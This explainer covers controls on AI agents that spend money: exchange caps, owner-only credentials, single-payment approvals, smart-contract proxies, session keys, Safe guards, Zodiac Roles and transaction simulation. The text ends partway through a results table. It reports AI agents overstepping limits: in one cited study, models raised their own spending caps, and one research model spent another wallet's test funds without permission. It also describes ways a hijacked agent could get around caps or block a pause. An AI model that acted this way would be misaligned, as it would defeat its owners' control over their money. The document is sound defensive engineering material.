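### Limits on an exchange's servers

An agent that trades through an exchange account doesn't need a private key. The exchange holds the assets and updates its own records after each trade, so it can enforce limits before accepting an order. The Paypers reported that Coinbase introduced Agent Controls for this purpose in November 2026. The owner can cap the size of each trade and the volume traded in any 24 hours, and can set an automatic stop after a chosen percentage loss.

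Coinbase checks every new or edited order against the two caps. If an order would exceed either cap, Coinbase refuses it and reports the amount still available. A cap of zero pauses all the agent's orders, while an account with no cap has no limit. If a cap applies and Coinbase can't value an order, it refuses the order. Cobo skips the limit when it can't value one.

Coinbase checks an estimate of the order's value, made when the agent submits the order, that leaves out fees. A market order, which executes at the best available price, can therefore cost more than the cap. For purchases, the agent can avoid this by stating how many dollars to spend instead of how much of the asset to buy. An owner who doesn't want to rely on the agent to do this can set the cap somewhat below the highest amount they would accept.

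Closing a position, converting currency, and transferring funds between the owner's own portfolios don't count toward the caps. Because closing is exempt, a cap can't stop the owner from exiting a losing position.

The agent's tools let it withdraw money only to buy data from a list of approved providers through x402, for up to 5 USDC per payment. An agent told to spend 1 USDC in total could still make a hundred purchases of 5 USDC each, spending 500 USDC, unless another control on the account stopped it.

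The caps limit how much the agent trades, but they don't prevent it from making bad trades. Coinbase advises owners to give the agent a separate portfolio that contains only what they are willing to risk. These portfolios support only direct purchases and sales of cryptocurrency. US futures are available only in the default portfolio, so an owner who wants the agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio.

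### Who may change a limit

A spending cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise it, so the owner needs a credential that the agent doesn't have. The owner changes the Agent Controls settings in the Coinbase app or on the website, after logging in with a password and a second factor. Cobo's *Technical architecture* describes an agent credential that can only submit requests, and a separate service that holds the owner's credential and handles approvals and policy changes. In agent-wallet, a small open-source project, the agent can request a payment, read the wallet's state and list its spending authorisations, but has no tool for approving a payment, creating an authorisation or lifting a freeze (*Core concepts*).

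On-chain wallets need the same separation. The TON blockchain's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes an unaudited preview contract that stores the owner's address separately from the agent's public key, so it can accept payments signed by the agent but changes to the rules only from the owner. In Polygon's *Setup and wallets*, the operator reviews the limits in a browser when creating the wallet, and the resulting session lasts six months. A mistake in the limits could last that long, so the operator should read them carefully.

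Separate credentials don't help if the agent can reach the owner's. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that most of the ten models they tested raised their own spending cap at least once when the approval channel was within reach. The owner should therefore keep logins, confirmation messages and recovery methods on accounts and devices the agent can't access.

Delaying increases to a spending limit gives the owner time to notice an unauthorised change. Suppose a thief gets the owner's login and raises the cap from 100 to 10,000 dollars a day. If increases take effect after 48 hours and the service notifies the owner at once, the thief can take about 200 dollars under the old cap during the delay, and the owner can cancel the increase. Notification and cancellation should use a different channel from the login so that the thief can't interfere with either. Lower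 limits should take effect immediately, because an owner who suspects a theft can't wait two days.

The delay has to cover every change that could let the agent spend more, such as a new approved recipient, an additional policy, a different price source or a shorter delay. A smart contract can enforce the delay against everyone, including the company that runs the wallet service. But anyone who can replace the contract's code immediately can remove the delay.

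Even a legitimate change can interrupt enforcement. To add one address to an existing list, an owner using Circle has to reset the rules on that blockchain and enter them again. The list doesn't apply between these two steps, so it is safer to pause the agent first.

### Approving one exact payment

An owner who receives an unusual invoice for 500 dollars can approve that single payment without raising the cap. In Cobo's *Policy engine*, the service holds such a request for the owner and gives the agent a reference number it can use to check the decision later.

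New accounts in Ekubo's wallet start with an empty policy, so ordinarily every transaction waits for the owner's approval. The owner can add rules that allow calls, deny them or send them for review, and the first rule that matches a call determines the result. If a transaction contains several calls, the strictest result applies to all of them. The owner can't override a denial from the review screen, so a deny rule holds even if someone persuades the owner to approve the payment.

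The approval has to apply to one exact transaction. The owner's device can sign a fingerprint

*h* = *H*(chain, contract, recipient, amount, sequence number, deadline)

where *H* is a hash function. Before signing the payment, the service computes *h* again from the transaction in its own memory and compares the two. If the agent has changed the recipient or turned 40 dollars into 4,000, the fingerprints differ. The sequence number prevents a second use of the approval, and the deadline prevents a late one. A swap needs slightly different treatment because prices move. The fingerprint can include the minimum amount of ether to receive, so the approval stays valid unless the terms become worse than the owner accepted.

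The owner also has to see the real transaction. If the agent can control the screen, it can display the translator's invoice while the owner approves a payment to someone else. An enclave alone doesn't solve this. According to text/plain, code inside a Windows enclave can't display anything, and even if it could show a confirmation window, other software could disguise it.

The hardware-wallet maker Ledger argues in *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) that approvals on a phone or laptop aren't secure enough, because malware may run there. A separate device with its own screen avoids this problem, provided that it shows the decoded recipient and amount and not just a fingerprint. Ledger sells such devices, but its argument does apply to an agent with access to the owner's computer. When it published the article, Ledger already offered command-line tools for its existing products but was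 still looking for the first users of its policies and approval queue for agents.

A confirmation prompt in a chat window gives much weaker protection. When Coinbase tested its trading connection, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. An owner who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would lose that safeguard, but Coinbase's server-side caps would still apply.

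### What approvals cost

Every approval takes time. If the firm's agent makes 200 payments a day of 50 cents each and the owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 100 minutes. At 30 dollars an hour, that is 50 dollars of work to check 100 dollars of spending. The agent also has to wait, which may matter more. Reppel and Nickerson give the example of an agent that finds a better return on the owner's savings at three in the morning and moves the money without waking anybody.

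Frequent requests also make the reviews less reliable. If only one invoice in a thousand is forged, the owner may start approving requests without reading them. A manipulated agent could exploit this approval fatigue by sending requests until the owner approves one. The service can limit open requests and block repeats of a refused one. An unanswered request should expire without a payment. The default expiry time in agent-wallet is 24 hours, according to its *Operator guide*.

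The owner can keep the number of requests low by reviewing only payments above 20 dollars and payments to new recipients. If this leaves three requests a day, the owner can review each one for several minutes. The approval screen in agent-wallet shows the amount, the payee, a note and the reason the payment needs review. Other payments go through unreviewed, but the daily cap limits the loss from them.

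### A limit binds an account, not an agent

Each of these limits applies to one wallet or exchange account, but an agent may have access to others. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model spent test funds from an account it had no permission to use.

This can happen with the owner's own accounts too. Circle's command-line tool operates both Agent Wallets, which have Circle's spending policies, and local wallets that a user imports with a private key. A cap on the Agent Wallet doesn't restrict payments from a local wallet. Before giving an agent access to a computer, the owner should remove any other private keys, recovery phrases and payment logins from the computer, or run the agent on a machine that never held them.

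An agent can also move money from a limited account into an unlimited one. If it can create accounts, it could pay 100 dollars into a new one each day without exceeding the daily cap, and after 30 days it would control 3,000 dollars that no policy covers. A list of approved recipients prevents this, as long as the agent can't add its own account to the list.

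## On-chain transaction proxies: smart-contract wallets that refuse forbidden calls

A signing service enforces limits only on the transactions it signs, and the owner has to trust whoever runs it. The owner can instead put the rules in a smart-contract wallet, an account in which a program on the blockchain controls which payments go through. The program is an on-chain transaction proxy if the agent can reach the funds only through it and it rejects calls that break the spending policy. The agent still has a private key, but the key only lets it send requests to the program. DX Terminal Pro's vaults gave its agents a restricted role of this kind.

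### A small proxy, step by step

The translator's firm could move its USDC into a contract like this one:

```
state:  owner, agent, paused
        allowed[contract, function]
        cap, period, start, spent

execute(contract, data):
    require caller = agent
    require not paused
    require allowed[contract, function in data]
    (recipient, amount) := arguments in data

    if now ≥ start + period:
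        start := now,  spent := 0
    require spent + amount ≤ cap
    spent := spent + amount

    call contract with data, sending no ether
    require the call succeeded

set_rules(...), set_paused(...), withdraw(...):
    require caller = owner
```

If the condition after `require` is false, the whole transaction reverts. The firm allows one function, `transfer` in the USDC contract, and sets a cap of 100 dollars per 24 hours. To pay the translator's 40 dollars, the agent signs a transaction addressed to the proxy, with the USDC payment inside it. The network then runs the proxy's code:

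1. The agent's account sent the request, and the proxy isn't paused.
2. The inner call begins with the four bytes `a9059cbb`, which identify `transfer`. The USDC contract and this function are on the list.
3. The rest of the data contains the translator's address and 40,000,000, or 40 dollars. The total so far is 0, so the payment fits under the cap, and `spent` becomes 40 dollars.
4. The proxy calls the USDC contract, which subtracts 40 dollars from the proxy's balance and adds them to the translator's.

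Two hours later, the agent tries to send another 70 dollars. The request passes the same checks until it reaches the cap, which it would exceed because 40 + 70 = 110. The transaction reverts, `spent` stays at 40, and the agent's account pays only the network fee.

The proxy doesn't need the reservations that a signing service uses, because the network executes transactions one after another. If the agent sends two 60-dollar payments at once, the second to execute reverts because it would bring the total to 120 dollars. If the USDC contract itself rejects a transfer, for example because Circle has frozen the recipient, the revert also undoes the addition to `spent`. But the proxy resets at fixed times, so it has the same weakness around a reset as a calendar-day cap.

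### What a wallet may check before execution

To use this proxy, the agent needs a separate ordinary account with ether for fees. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* standard removes this requirement. According to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*, Vitalik Buterin and co-authors proposed it in 2021, and its central contract has been live on Ethereum since 1 March 2023.

Under this standard, the agent signs a user operation instead of a transaction. The operation contains the wallet's address, a sequence number, the call to make, gas limits, a maximum fee and the signature. The agent sends it to a bundler, a server that combines operations from many wallets into one transaction and collects their fees. This transaction calls a shared contract named EntryPoint, which validates all the operations and then executes them. During validation, EntryPoint calls each wallet's `validateUserOp` function, which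 checks the signature and pays the fee. A third party can also pay the fee through a contract called a paymaster, so the firm's wallet may not need any ether.

A payment refused during validation costs the wallet nothing, because bundlers test validation in advance and drop operations that fail. If a rule stops the call during execution, the wallet still pays for gas. But validation doesn't suit every rule, because bundlers need to know that an operation that passes their test will still pass when it reaches a block. Otherwise, an attacker could flood them with operations that look valid, become invalid moments later and never pay.

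Ethereum's *ERC-7562* therefore restricts what validation code can read. The code can't read the time or the block number, and it can read ether balances only if the wallet has locked up a deposit, for which the standard recommends roughly 1,000 dollars' worth. It can read the wallet's own storage and the wallet's entries in other contracts, but normally not an exchange's prices. Even established wallets can break these rules. Developers had to rework the Safe wallet's contract because of how it read the remaining gas, according to *Request Blog Post about Upgrading Wallet Contract to 1.4.1*, a thread on Safe's forum.

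Under these restrictions, a wallet can easily check a cap per payment, but a daily cap requires the date and a dollar limit on ether requires a price. For a daily cap, the wallet can use the start and end times that `validateUserOp` can return, since the operation is valid only between them. The agent can specify the day in its operation, and the wallet can check that day's spending total and return the day's first and last seconds as the start and end times. For a dollar limit, the agent would have to attach a recent price quote signed by a source the wallet trusts.

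Checking such limits during execution is usually simpler, although rejected calls then cost gas. The wallet must both check and update the total during execution, or two payments in one bundle could both pass against the same outdated total. Ethereum's standard normally allows only one operation per wallet in a bundle, but bundlers enforce this off-chain, and anyone can run a bundler.

The owner also has to limit fees, which a cap on transfers doesn't cover. The signer chooses the value of `preVerificationGas`, a field meant to cover the bundler's overhead. A thief who stole the agent's key could set it to 10 million units, offer 100 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, and submit the operation through their own bundler. The wallet would pay the thief one ether in fees, although the call itself transferred nothing. To prevent this, the wallet can reject high fees during validation and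 keep only a little ether for gas.

A hijacked agent might also obstruct the owner's attempt to pause the wallet. Ethereum's validation rules allow a wallet without a deposit at most four pending operations in the bundlers' shared queue, and the agent could fill all four places. The owner should therefore be able to pause the wallet with an ordinary transaction as well.

### Session keys and modules

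A session key is a revocable key that a wallet accepts only for certain actions, amounts and times. The owner registers the key in the wallet with its permissions and an expiry date. When the agent signs an operation with this key, the wallet checks the call against the permissions and returns the expiry date as the operation's end time. If someone steals the key, the owner can delete its entry without moving any funds. Ethereum's *ERC-6900* lists session keys and spending limits among the features developers can build by customising a wallet's validation and execution.

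Different wallets used to add such features in incompatible ways. Ethereum's *ERC-7579*, an alternative to ERC-6900, defines a common format for modules, contracts that plug into a wallet. A validator module checks whether a signature authorises an operation, so it can implement session keys. An executor module can make the wallet send transactions without a new signature, such as subscription payments.

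Spending rules can go into a hook, another type of module. Before execution, the wallet calls the hook's `preCheck` function with the caller's address, the ether value and the full call data. After execution, it calls `postCheck` with any data that `preCheck` returned. Either function can make the transaction revert. A wallet that supports hooks must run them for executor modules too, so an executor can't bypass them.

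However, hooks are optional. OpenZeppelin, a publisher of widely used contract code, puts them in a separate version of its wallet (*Account Modules*). The standard also recommends but does not require running hooks when a wallet installs a module. If a session key can call the wallet's `installModule` function and no hook checks the call, the agent could install a validator that has no limits. The session key's permissions should therefore exclude the wallet's administrative functions.

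Ethereum's *ERC-8286* proposes extending the same module system to wallets whose validation is part of Ethereum's core protocol.

### Delegations with conditions

With a delegation, the owner signs a message that names the agent and lists conditions, and the agent presents this message whenever it acts. The owner doesn't have to register permissions in the wallet first. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* describes the contracts, called enforcers, that check the conditions. For the translator's firm, one enforcer could restrict calls to the USDC contract, another could allow only `transfer`, and a third could limit the amount. Every condition has to hold, so adding one can only make the delegation stricter.

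The owner pays no gas to sign a delegation, but cancelling it takes a transaction. An unused delegation doesn't appear on the blockchain, so the owner has to keep a list of the ones they have signed. If each delegation has a separate spending count, an agent with two delegations of 100 dollars a day can spend 200 dollars a day.

### Safe's modules and guards

Safe reports that its smart-contract wallets secured $57.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Safe's *What is a transaction guard?* explains that the core contract supports only one kind of rule, which requires a certain number of owners to sign, such as two out of three. A module can bypass this requirement, while a guard adds restrictions on top of it.

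Before an owner-signed transaction runs, a guard receives the recipient, value, data, type of operation, gas settings, signatures and sender. Afterwards, it receives the transaction's hash and success status, and can read the blockchain's new state. The example guard in Safe's tutorial blocks delegatecalls. A delegatecall runs another contract's code as if it belonged to the wallet, which lets that code spend the wallet's money and rewrite its stored rules.

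The obvious way to add an agent is to let it act through a module, so that nobody has to sign each payment. Before version 1.5.0 of Safe's wallet, guards checked only transactions signed by the owners, so a guard that blocked payments to unknown contracts restricted a firm's directors but not its agent. Safe (2025) fixed this by adding module guards, which check the transactions that modules start. Developers can still miss the fix because, according to Safe's *Migrate to v7*, Safe's programming library creates version 1.4.1 wallets by default.

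Older wallets can instead use Ethereum's *ERC-5005*, the standard behind a family of Safe extensions called Zodiac, which lets a module have its own guard. This protects the wallet only if every module that can move money has one.

The agent's permissions must also exclude calls to the wallet's own address. The wallet changes its guards and owners through such calls, so an agent that could make them might remove the guard or add itself as an owner. A test in Safe's tutorial removes the guard through an ordinary owner-signed transaction, which the guard allows because it isn't a delegatecall. An agent with enough owner keys to sign alone could do the same.

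A faulty guard can also block every transaction and lock the funds, according to Safe's *Guards*. Safe's *setModuleGuard* gives a similar warning and advises owners to plan a way to recover. Owners should test that they can remove a guard before putting much money in the wallet.

### Zodiac Roles: conditions on every argument

The Zodiac Roles Modifier is an extension that sits between an agent and a wallet such as Safe. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* describes how an owner creates roles, assigns them to addresses and chooses which contracts, functions and argument values each role may use. Its developer, Gnosis Guild, writes these permissions as trees of conditions. For the translator's firm, a tree could look like this:

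```
call to USDC's transfer(recipient, amount)
└─ all of:
     recipient is one of:  translator, web host
     amount is within the allowance "daily"
```

The contract evaluates the tree by decoding the call data and testing each argument against its condition. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* gives a more complicated example, a swap on the exchange Balancer. The role may only swap between WETH, a token version of ether, and the stablecoin DAI, and only through one specified pool. The conditions also require the wallet to be both the sender and the recipient. Without the recipient condition, a hijacked agent could make a permitted swap and have the exchange send the proceeds to a thief.

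The allowance works much like a token bucket, but it refills in steps. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* defines five stored numbers: the amount added per period, the maximum that can build up, the length of the period, the current balance and the time of the last refill. They fit into two of Ethereum's 32-byte storage slots, and a payment changes only the second. The contract updates the allowance only if the call succeeds. Developers can add custom conditions, but these can't keep a running total because they can't detect whether the transaction will succeed.

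ENS, which issues readable names for Ethereum addresses, uses Roles to restrict how its endowment is managed. According to ENS's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, karpatkey, the company that manages the endowment, can carry out only transactions that fit a policy approved by a vote. That proposal moved ENS to the second version of Roles, which introduced spending limits. Although karpatkey is a company, the contract would enforce the same conditions on an AI agent.

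| Mechanism | When it runs | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 validation | Before execution, in the bundler's test and on the blockchain | The whole user operation, including fees, and the wallet's own storage | The time, most prices and the result of the call |
| ERC-7579 hook | Before and after each execution | The caller, ether value, call data and blockchain state | Signed messages, and module installation in some wallets |
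| Caveat enforcer | When the agent uses a delegation | The proposed call and the blockchain state | Anything the agent does without the delegation |
| Safe guard | Before and after an owner-signed transaction | The transaction, its signatures and the state afterwards | Transactions from modules |
| Safe module guard | Before and after a module's transaction | The recipient, value, data, operation type and module | Owner-signed transactions |
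| Zodiac Roles | Before a call reaches the wallet | Every decoded argument, the ether value and allowances | Owner-signed transactions and other modules |

### EIP-7702: contract code on an ordinary account

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets an ordinary account run a contract's code, so its owner can add programmable rules without moving money to a new address. The owner signs an authorisation with the contract's address, and the network stores a pointer to the contract in the account. Any call to the account then runs the contract's code with the account's own money and storage. The pointer stays until the owner changes or removes it. One use Buterin and colleagues propose is a sub-key that can spend up to 1% of the account's balance per day.

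But the original private key still gives full control of the account. A transaction signed with that key goes straight to the USDC contract without running the wallet code that enforces the daily cap. Whoever holds the key can also replace the wallet code or remove it. Limits in the wallet code therefore restrict an agent only if the agent has a session key and cannot read the original key.

*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft proposal, would let the wallet's code permanently disable the original key. The key could then no longer sign transactions or change the account's code. It could still sign token permits, because token contracts check those signatures themselves. Another Ethereum proposal would close this gap for accounts that have switched to permanent contract code by changing the function that many contracts use to check signatures.

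These accounts also make lists of trusted addresses less reliable. Halborn's *EIP-7702 Security Considerations* shows how the holder of an approved account can give it code that lets anyone act through it. In the small proxy, `require caller = agent` would then no longer ensure that the agent made the request. The cap would still apply, but other people's requests would also count toward it.

### Calls that obey the rules and still do harm

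A list of allowed functions doesn't restrict their arguments. The small proxy lets a hijacked agent send 100 dollars a day to a thief because it never checks the recipient. Other harmful arguments are harder to spot. Swap functions often take a minimum amount to receive as an argument, and an agent that sets it to zero accepts any price. Gnosis Guild's conditions can use a price source to compare the amounts on both sides of a swap, but the owner has to know that this argument needs a condition.

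Call data can also contain other calls. Many exchange contracts have a function that takes a list of instructions and carries them out in order. If the owner allows this function without conditions on the list, the agent can include an instruction that the proxy would reject if sent separately, so the rule must cover every item. Gnosis Guild offers both `ArrayEvery`, which requires all items to satisfy a condition, and `ArraySome`, which requires just one. An owner who chose `ArraySome` by mistake would let the agent add an unauthorized transfer to a list containing one legitimate payment.

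The largest documented theft of this general kind deceived human signers, not an AI agent. Bankless' *The $1.4B Hack That Safenet Was Built to Prevent* describes how attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website that the exchange Bybit used to approve transactions. The website showed a routine transfer, but three of the six signers were approving a delegatecall that replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' own and gave them 401,000 ether. A guard like the one in Safe's tutorial would have blocked the delegatecall regardless of what the website displayed.

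Safe has since developed Safenet, in which a group of outside organisations checks transactions. The Block reported that these organisations sign an attestation if a transaction passes, and that a guard on the owner's wallet can verify the attestation. This allows checks too complex for a contract, but the owner again depends on outside organisations.

Token approvals can get around a proxy's cap, or any other limit that counts only transfers. If the firm lets the agent call `approve`, perhaps because an exchange needs permission to withdraw USDC, the approved address can later take the money by calling the USDC contract, which never runs the proxy's code. Pausing the proxy doesn't prevent this. The owner has to set the approval back to zero, so the proxy should let them do this while it is paused. A rule for `approve` should limit both the address and the amount.

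A permit is a signed message that approves token spending, so an agent can use one without sending a transaction. A smart-contract wallet has no private key, but it can confirm to other contracts that a signature is valid. An ERC-7579 wallet can pass this check to a validator module, but its hooks cover only executions, so they don't check permits. The validator can't add the permit's amount to a running total either, because the standard forbids it from changing stored data during the check. If the validator accepts the agent's session key for any message, the agent can sign a permit for the wallet's whole balance in any token that accepts such signatures. The safest rule is to reject signed messages from a session key, or to accept only specific types.

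The contracts on an allowlist can change too. Many, including USDC, are upgradeable. The address users call forwards each call to code at a second address, and an administrator can change which address that is. A rule that allows `transfer` would still match the same four bytes after an upgrade, even if the new code did something else. The wallet's owner has to trust the administrator or watch for upgrades.

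Finally, the wallet may contain a bug. Many Parity wallets shared a library contract that nobody had initialised, so in November 2017 a user was able to take control of it and delete it. This froze more than 500,000 ether. Initialisation is also a risk with EIP-7702. The authorisation sets an account's code but doesn't run it, so an attacker could call the initialisation function before the account holder does and become the owner, unless the contract requires the account holder's signature. An upgrade can also make a wallet enforce the wrong cap, if the new code reads the cap from a storage slot where the old code kept another number.

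Audits reduce these risks but also show how much code there is to check. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) describes a review of over 40 contracts that included formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check that code has certain properties. A firm that pays a few invoices a day is probably safer with an audited wallet and a short list of rules than with a proxy it wrote itself.

### Gas, separate chains and public rules

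Spending rules cost little to enforce, and most of the extra cost comes from the system around them. Updating a stored counter, for example, takes about 5,000 gas, or about 1 cent if gas costs 1 gwei and ether costs $2,500.

| Operation | Gas | Cost at 1 gwei | Cost at 20 gwei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base cost of any Ethereum transaction | 21,000 | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| Overhead that bundlers add per user operation | 50,000 | $0.13 | $2.50 |
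| EIP-7702 authorisation, before any refund | 25,000 | $0.06 | $1.25 |
| Adding one address to an allowlist | About 22,000 | $0.06 | $1.10 |
| Maximum for validating a user operation | 500,000 | $1.25 | $25.00 |

At 20 gwei, the bundler's overhead would add about 6% to the translator's 40-dollar invoice, but it would be five times the size of a 50-cent payment. Agents that make small payments therefore usually need a cheaper network such as Base. Reserving too much gas also costs money. Under Ethereum's standard, if a call leaves at least 40,000 units of its reserved gas unused, the wallet pays for 10% of the unused amount. An agent that reserves 300,000 units and uses 100,000 pays for another 20,000.

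A contract on one blockchain can't enforce rules on another, so the owner has to set up a wallet, a list and a cap on each chain. Unless separate software coordinates the caps, the agent can spend their combined total. The wallet's address may also differ between chains. Safe reports that users accidentally sent funds to addresses on zkSync networks and couldn't recover them. Its version 1.5.0 solved this problem by keeping addresses consistent. EIP-7702 allows one authorisation to apply to every chain, but this is safe only if the address in it contains the same code on each chain.

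Anyone can read the rules on a public blockchain. Arbiscan, a website for browsing the Arbitrum blockchain, displays the source code of a Roles contract there. For ENS's endowment, *Self Audit* links to the contract that holds karpatkey's permissions and explains the token approvals and rule changes in one update. ENS's members can therefore check what karpatkey may do. If a private firm uses such a contract, outsiders can also see who its suppliers are, and a thief can look up exactly how much they can take before the cap stops them.

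Changing a rule requires a transaction, and often more than one person's agreement. The translator's firm might need two directors to sign before the agent can pay a new supplier, while ENS needs a vote. A pause takes effect only when the network executes it. On a network with a public pool of pending transactions, a thief with the agent's key could see the pending pause and pay a higher fee to get one more payment through first, though that payment would still have to fit within the cap.

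## Checking what a transaction does: simulation and on-chain post-conditions

Even if a wallet contract checks every argument of a call, the agent can still lose money, because the outcome also depends on the code the call reaches and the state of the blockchain at that moment. Suppose a firm lets its agent swap up to 10,000 USDC at a time for ether. In one of the attacks Ghosh used to test Proof-Gated Signing, an exchange contract quotes a fair price but pays out only 1% of the quoted amount. The agent's call contains the right tokens, a normal amount and the firm's own wallet as recipient, just as it would with an honest exchange. A list of approved contracts blocks this exchange only because it is unknown, and an approved exchange can pay just as badly if it holds too little ether or if its administrator replaces its code.

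A rule about the result, such as "the wallet must receive at least $9,850 worth of ether", covers all of these cases. To apply it, software has to predict what the transaction will do and then make sure the prediction still holds when the transaction executes.

### Running the transaction on a copy of the chain

Wallet software predicts a transaction's effects by simulating it. It copies the current balances, contract code and stored data, executes the transaction on this copy, and compares the wallet before and after. This doesn't change the real blockchain and costs no gas. For the exchange that returns 1% of the value sent, the simulation would show 10,000 USDC leaving the wallet and about $100 of ether arriving.

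Some harmful effects don't show up in balances, so Ghosh's software also checks which token allowances remain after the transaction. It also checks who owns the wallet's contracts, because in one of the attacks the agent transfers ownership of a treasury vault to the attacker, who empties it later.

The accuracy of a simulation depends on the accuracy of its copy of the blockchain's state. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* notes that wallets normally trust an outside provider for this data, and proposes verifying it with cryptographic proofs and several independent nodes. A malicious contract may also detect that it is running in a simulation and behave harmlessly there, which MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* calls a red-pill attack. In MetaMask's example, the preview shows a gain of 0.1 ether, but the real transaction drains the account.

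### How a correct simulation goes out of date

State drift can make even an accurate simulation wrong by the time the transaction executes. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes the theft of 143.45 ether, or about $461,000, from one person. The victim's wallet previewed a tiny gain. The phishing site then changed the data stored in its contract, and about 30 seconds later the victim signed a transaction that emptied the wallet. Scam Sniffer recommends refreshing the simulation before critical operations. That would have exposed the change in this case, but it would miss a change made after the victim signed.

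Trading bots exploit the same delay by buying just before the agent's swap and selling just after it, which *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) calls a sandwich attack. The swap's slippage limit restricts how far they can push the price.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives a small example from 10 May 2025. A trader paid 0.83 ether for a token called RATO and received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, or 5.8% less. The bot sold its tokens for about 128 dollars more than it had paid for them. There were on average more than 4,400 such attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

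Hiding a transaction from the public queue doesn't fully prevent sandwich attacks. *No Place to Hide* (2026) documents such attacks on swaps sent through protected channels on Ethereum, Base, Solana and Tron. On Ethereum and Tron, attackers made a gross profit of around 10 dollars per attack.

### Turning the simulation into a condition

Proof-Gated Signing deals with drift by adding post-conditions to the transaction. A post-condition is a requirement on a transaction's result. The wallet's contract checks it on the blockchain, and if it fails, the whole transaction reverts. A program that Ghosh calls the guard controls the signing key and handles each proposed transaction as follows:

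1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the chain.
2. It extracts the effects. It refuses to sign if money goes to an ordinary account that isn't an approved payee, if an untrusted address keeps an allowance, if one of the wallet's contracts changes hands, or if a token without a known price moves.
3. It checks that the loss is acceptable at every price within a band around the current one.
4. It derives the minimum outcome that the wallet must see, and proves that every outcome at least this good obeys the policy.
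5. It signs a call to the wallet's `executeChecked` function that contains both the transaction and the minimums. The wallet records the balances, carries out the transaction, compares the results with the minimums, and reverts everything if any result falls short.

The check on losses uses two quantities:

*L* = −Σ Δ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*<sub>*a*</sub> − Σ π<sub>*a*</sub> *p*<sub>*a*</sub>

*V* = Σ (max(−Δ<sub>*a*</sub>, 0) − π<sub>*a*</sub>) *p*<sub>*a*</sub>

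For each asset *a*, Δ<sub>*a*</sub> is the change in the wallet's balance, *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the price, and π<sub>*a*</sub> is the amount credited as payment to approved payees. *L* is the unexplained loss, the value that left the wallet and neither came back in another form nor reached an approved payee. *V* is the total outflow excluding those payments. If the wallet pays 40 USDC to an approved translator, *L* and *V* are both zero. If it swaps 10,000 USDC for 9,950 dollars' worth of ether, *L* is 50 and *V* is 10,000 at nominal prices.

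A transaction must satisfy both

*L* ≤ *sV* + *f*  and  *W*<sub>spent</sub> + *L* ≤ *W*<sub>max</sub>

where *s* is the share of the outflow that the agent may lose to fees and poor prices, and *f* is a fixed amount on top. *W*<sub>spent</sub> is the loss so far in the session, and *W*<sub>max</sub> is the session's budget for losses. Ghosh set *s* to 3%, *f* to 25 dollars and *W*<sub>max</sub> to 5,000 dollars.

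A wallet that makes small trades needs a small fixed amount. If *f* is 25 dollars, a 25-dollar swap could return nothing and still satisfy the first rule. A firm that swaps 20 dollars at a time to pay network fees would need to set *f* at a few cents.

### A swap of 10,000 USDC

Suppose that in the guard's simulation of the 10,000 USDC swap, the wallet receives ether worth $9,950. Ghosh's settings allow the actual return to be up to 1% below the simulated one and use a price band of ±0.5%. The worst case combines the smallest permitted return with the highest price for USDC and the lowest for ether.

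| Quantity | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum return | 0.99 × 9,950 | 9,850.50 |
| USDC sent, at its highest price | 1.005 × 10,000 | 10,050.00 |
| Minimum return, at ether's lowest price | 0.995 × 9,850.50 | 9,801.25 |
| Worst-case loss *L* | 10,050.00 − 9,801.25 | 248.75 |
| Permitted loss *sV* + *f* | 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 | 326.50 |

The worst-case loss is within the limit, so the guard signs if the session budget also has at least 248.75 dollars left. If a bot or a change in the exchange's code then reduces the return to 9,000 dollars, the wallet reverts the swap, and the firm keeps its 10,000 USDC and pays only the network fee. A return of 9,860 dollars would go through, although it is 90 dollars below the simulated amount.

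The wallet enforces the minimum as an amount of ether. At 2,500 dollars per ether, the simulated return is 3.98 ether and the minimum is 3.9402 ether. The contract doesn't need a price to check the minimum, so an attacker can't weaken the check by manipulating an on-chain price.

A lower simulated return leaves less room for the actual return to fall below it. If the simulated return is $9,800, a 1% tolerance could lead to a loss of $396.51, which is more than the guard allows. The guard then tries again with no tolerance, so the swap must return at least the simulated amount. If the simulated return is $9,750, the guard refuses to sign, because even a swap that returns the full simulated amount could lose $348.75 at the edge of the price band.

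The guard uses a solver for this search, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The solver looks for prices within the band and an outcome at or above the minimums that together break the policy. If it finds a combination, the guard reports it to the agent as the reason for refusal, as in Ghosh's example of a $3,458 loss with ether at $2,487.50 and USDC at $1.005. Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case always lies at the extremes and simple code could test them. A solver is useful for more complicated policies, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

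Ghosh proves that a transaction which completes without reverting obeys the loss rules at every price in the band, whatever happened on the chain after the simulation. The wallet measures the result in the same transaction as the swap, so nobody can change the state in between. Receiving more than the minimum only reduces the loss, so a proof for the minimum also covers every better outcome. But the test wallet also has an ordinary `execute` function without these checks, and an agent that obtained the key could call it.

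### 260 test cases

Ghosh tested the system on a local blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million in test assets. The test suite contained 14 types of attack and 12 types of honest activity, with ten variants of each. A program scripted the agent's proposals and the attacker's moves. Ghosh counted a case as harmful if attackers gained money or control of the vault with no defence in place, whether or not the transaction broke the policy.

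| Defence | Harmful cases prevented, of 140 | Honest cases passed, of 120 | Value stolen or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and loss rules, without post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
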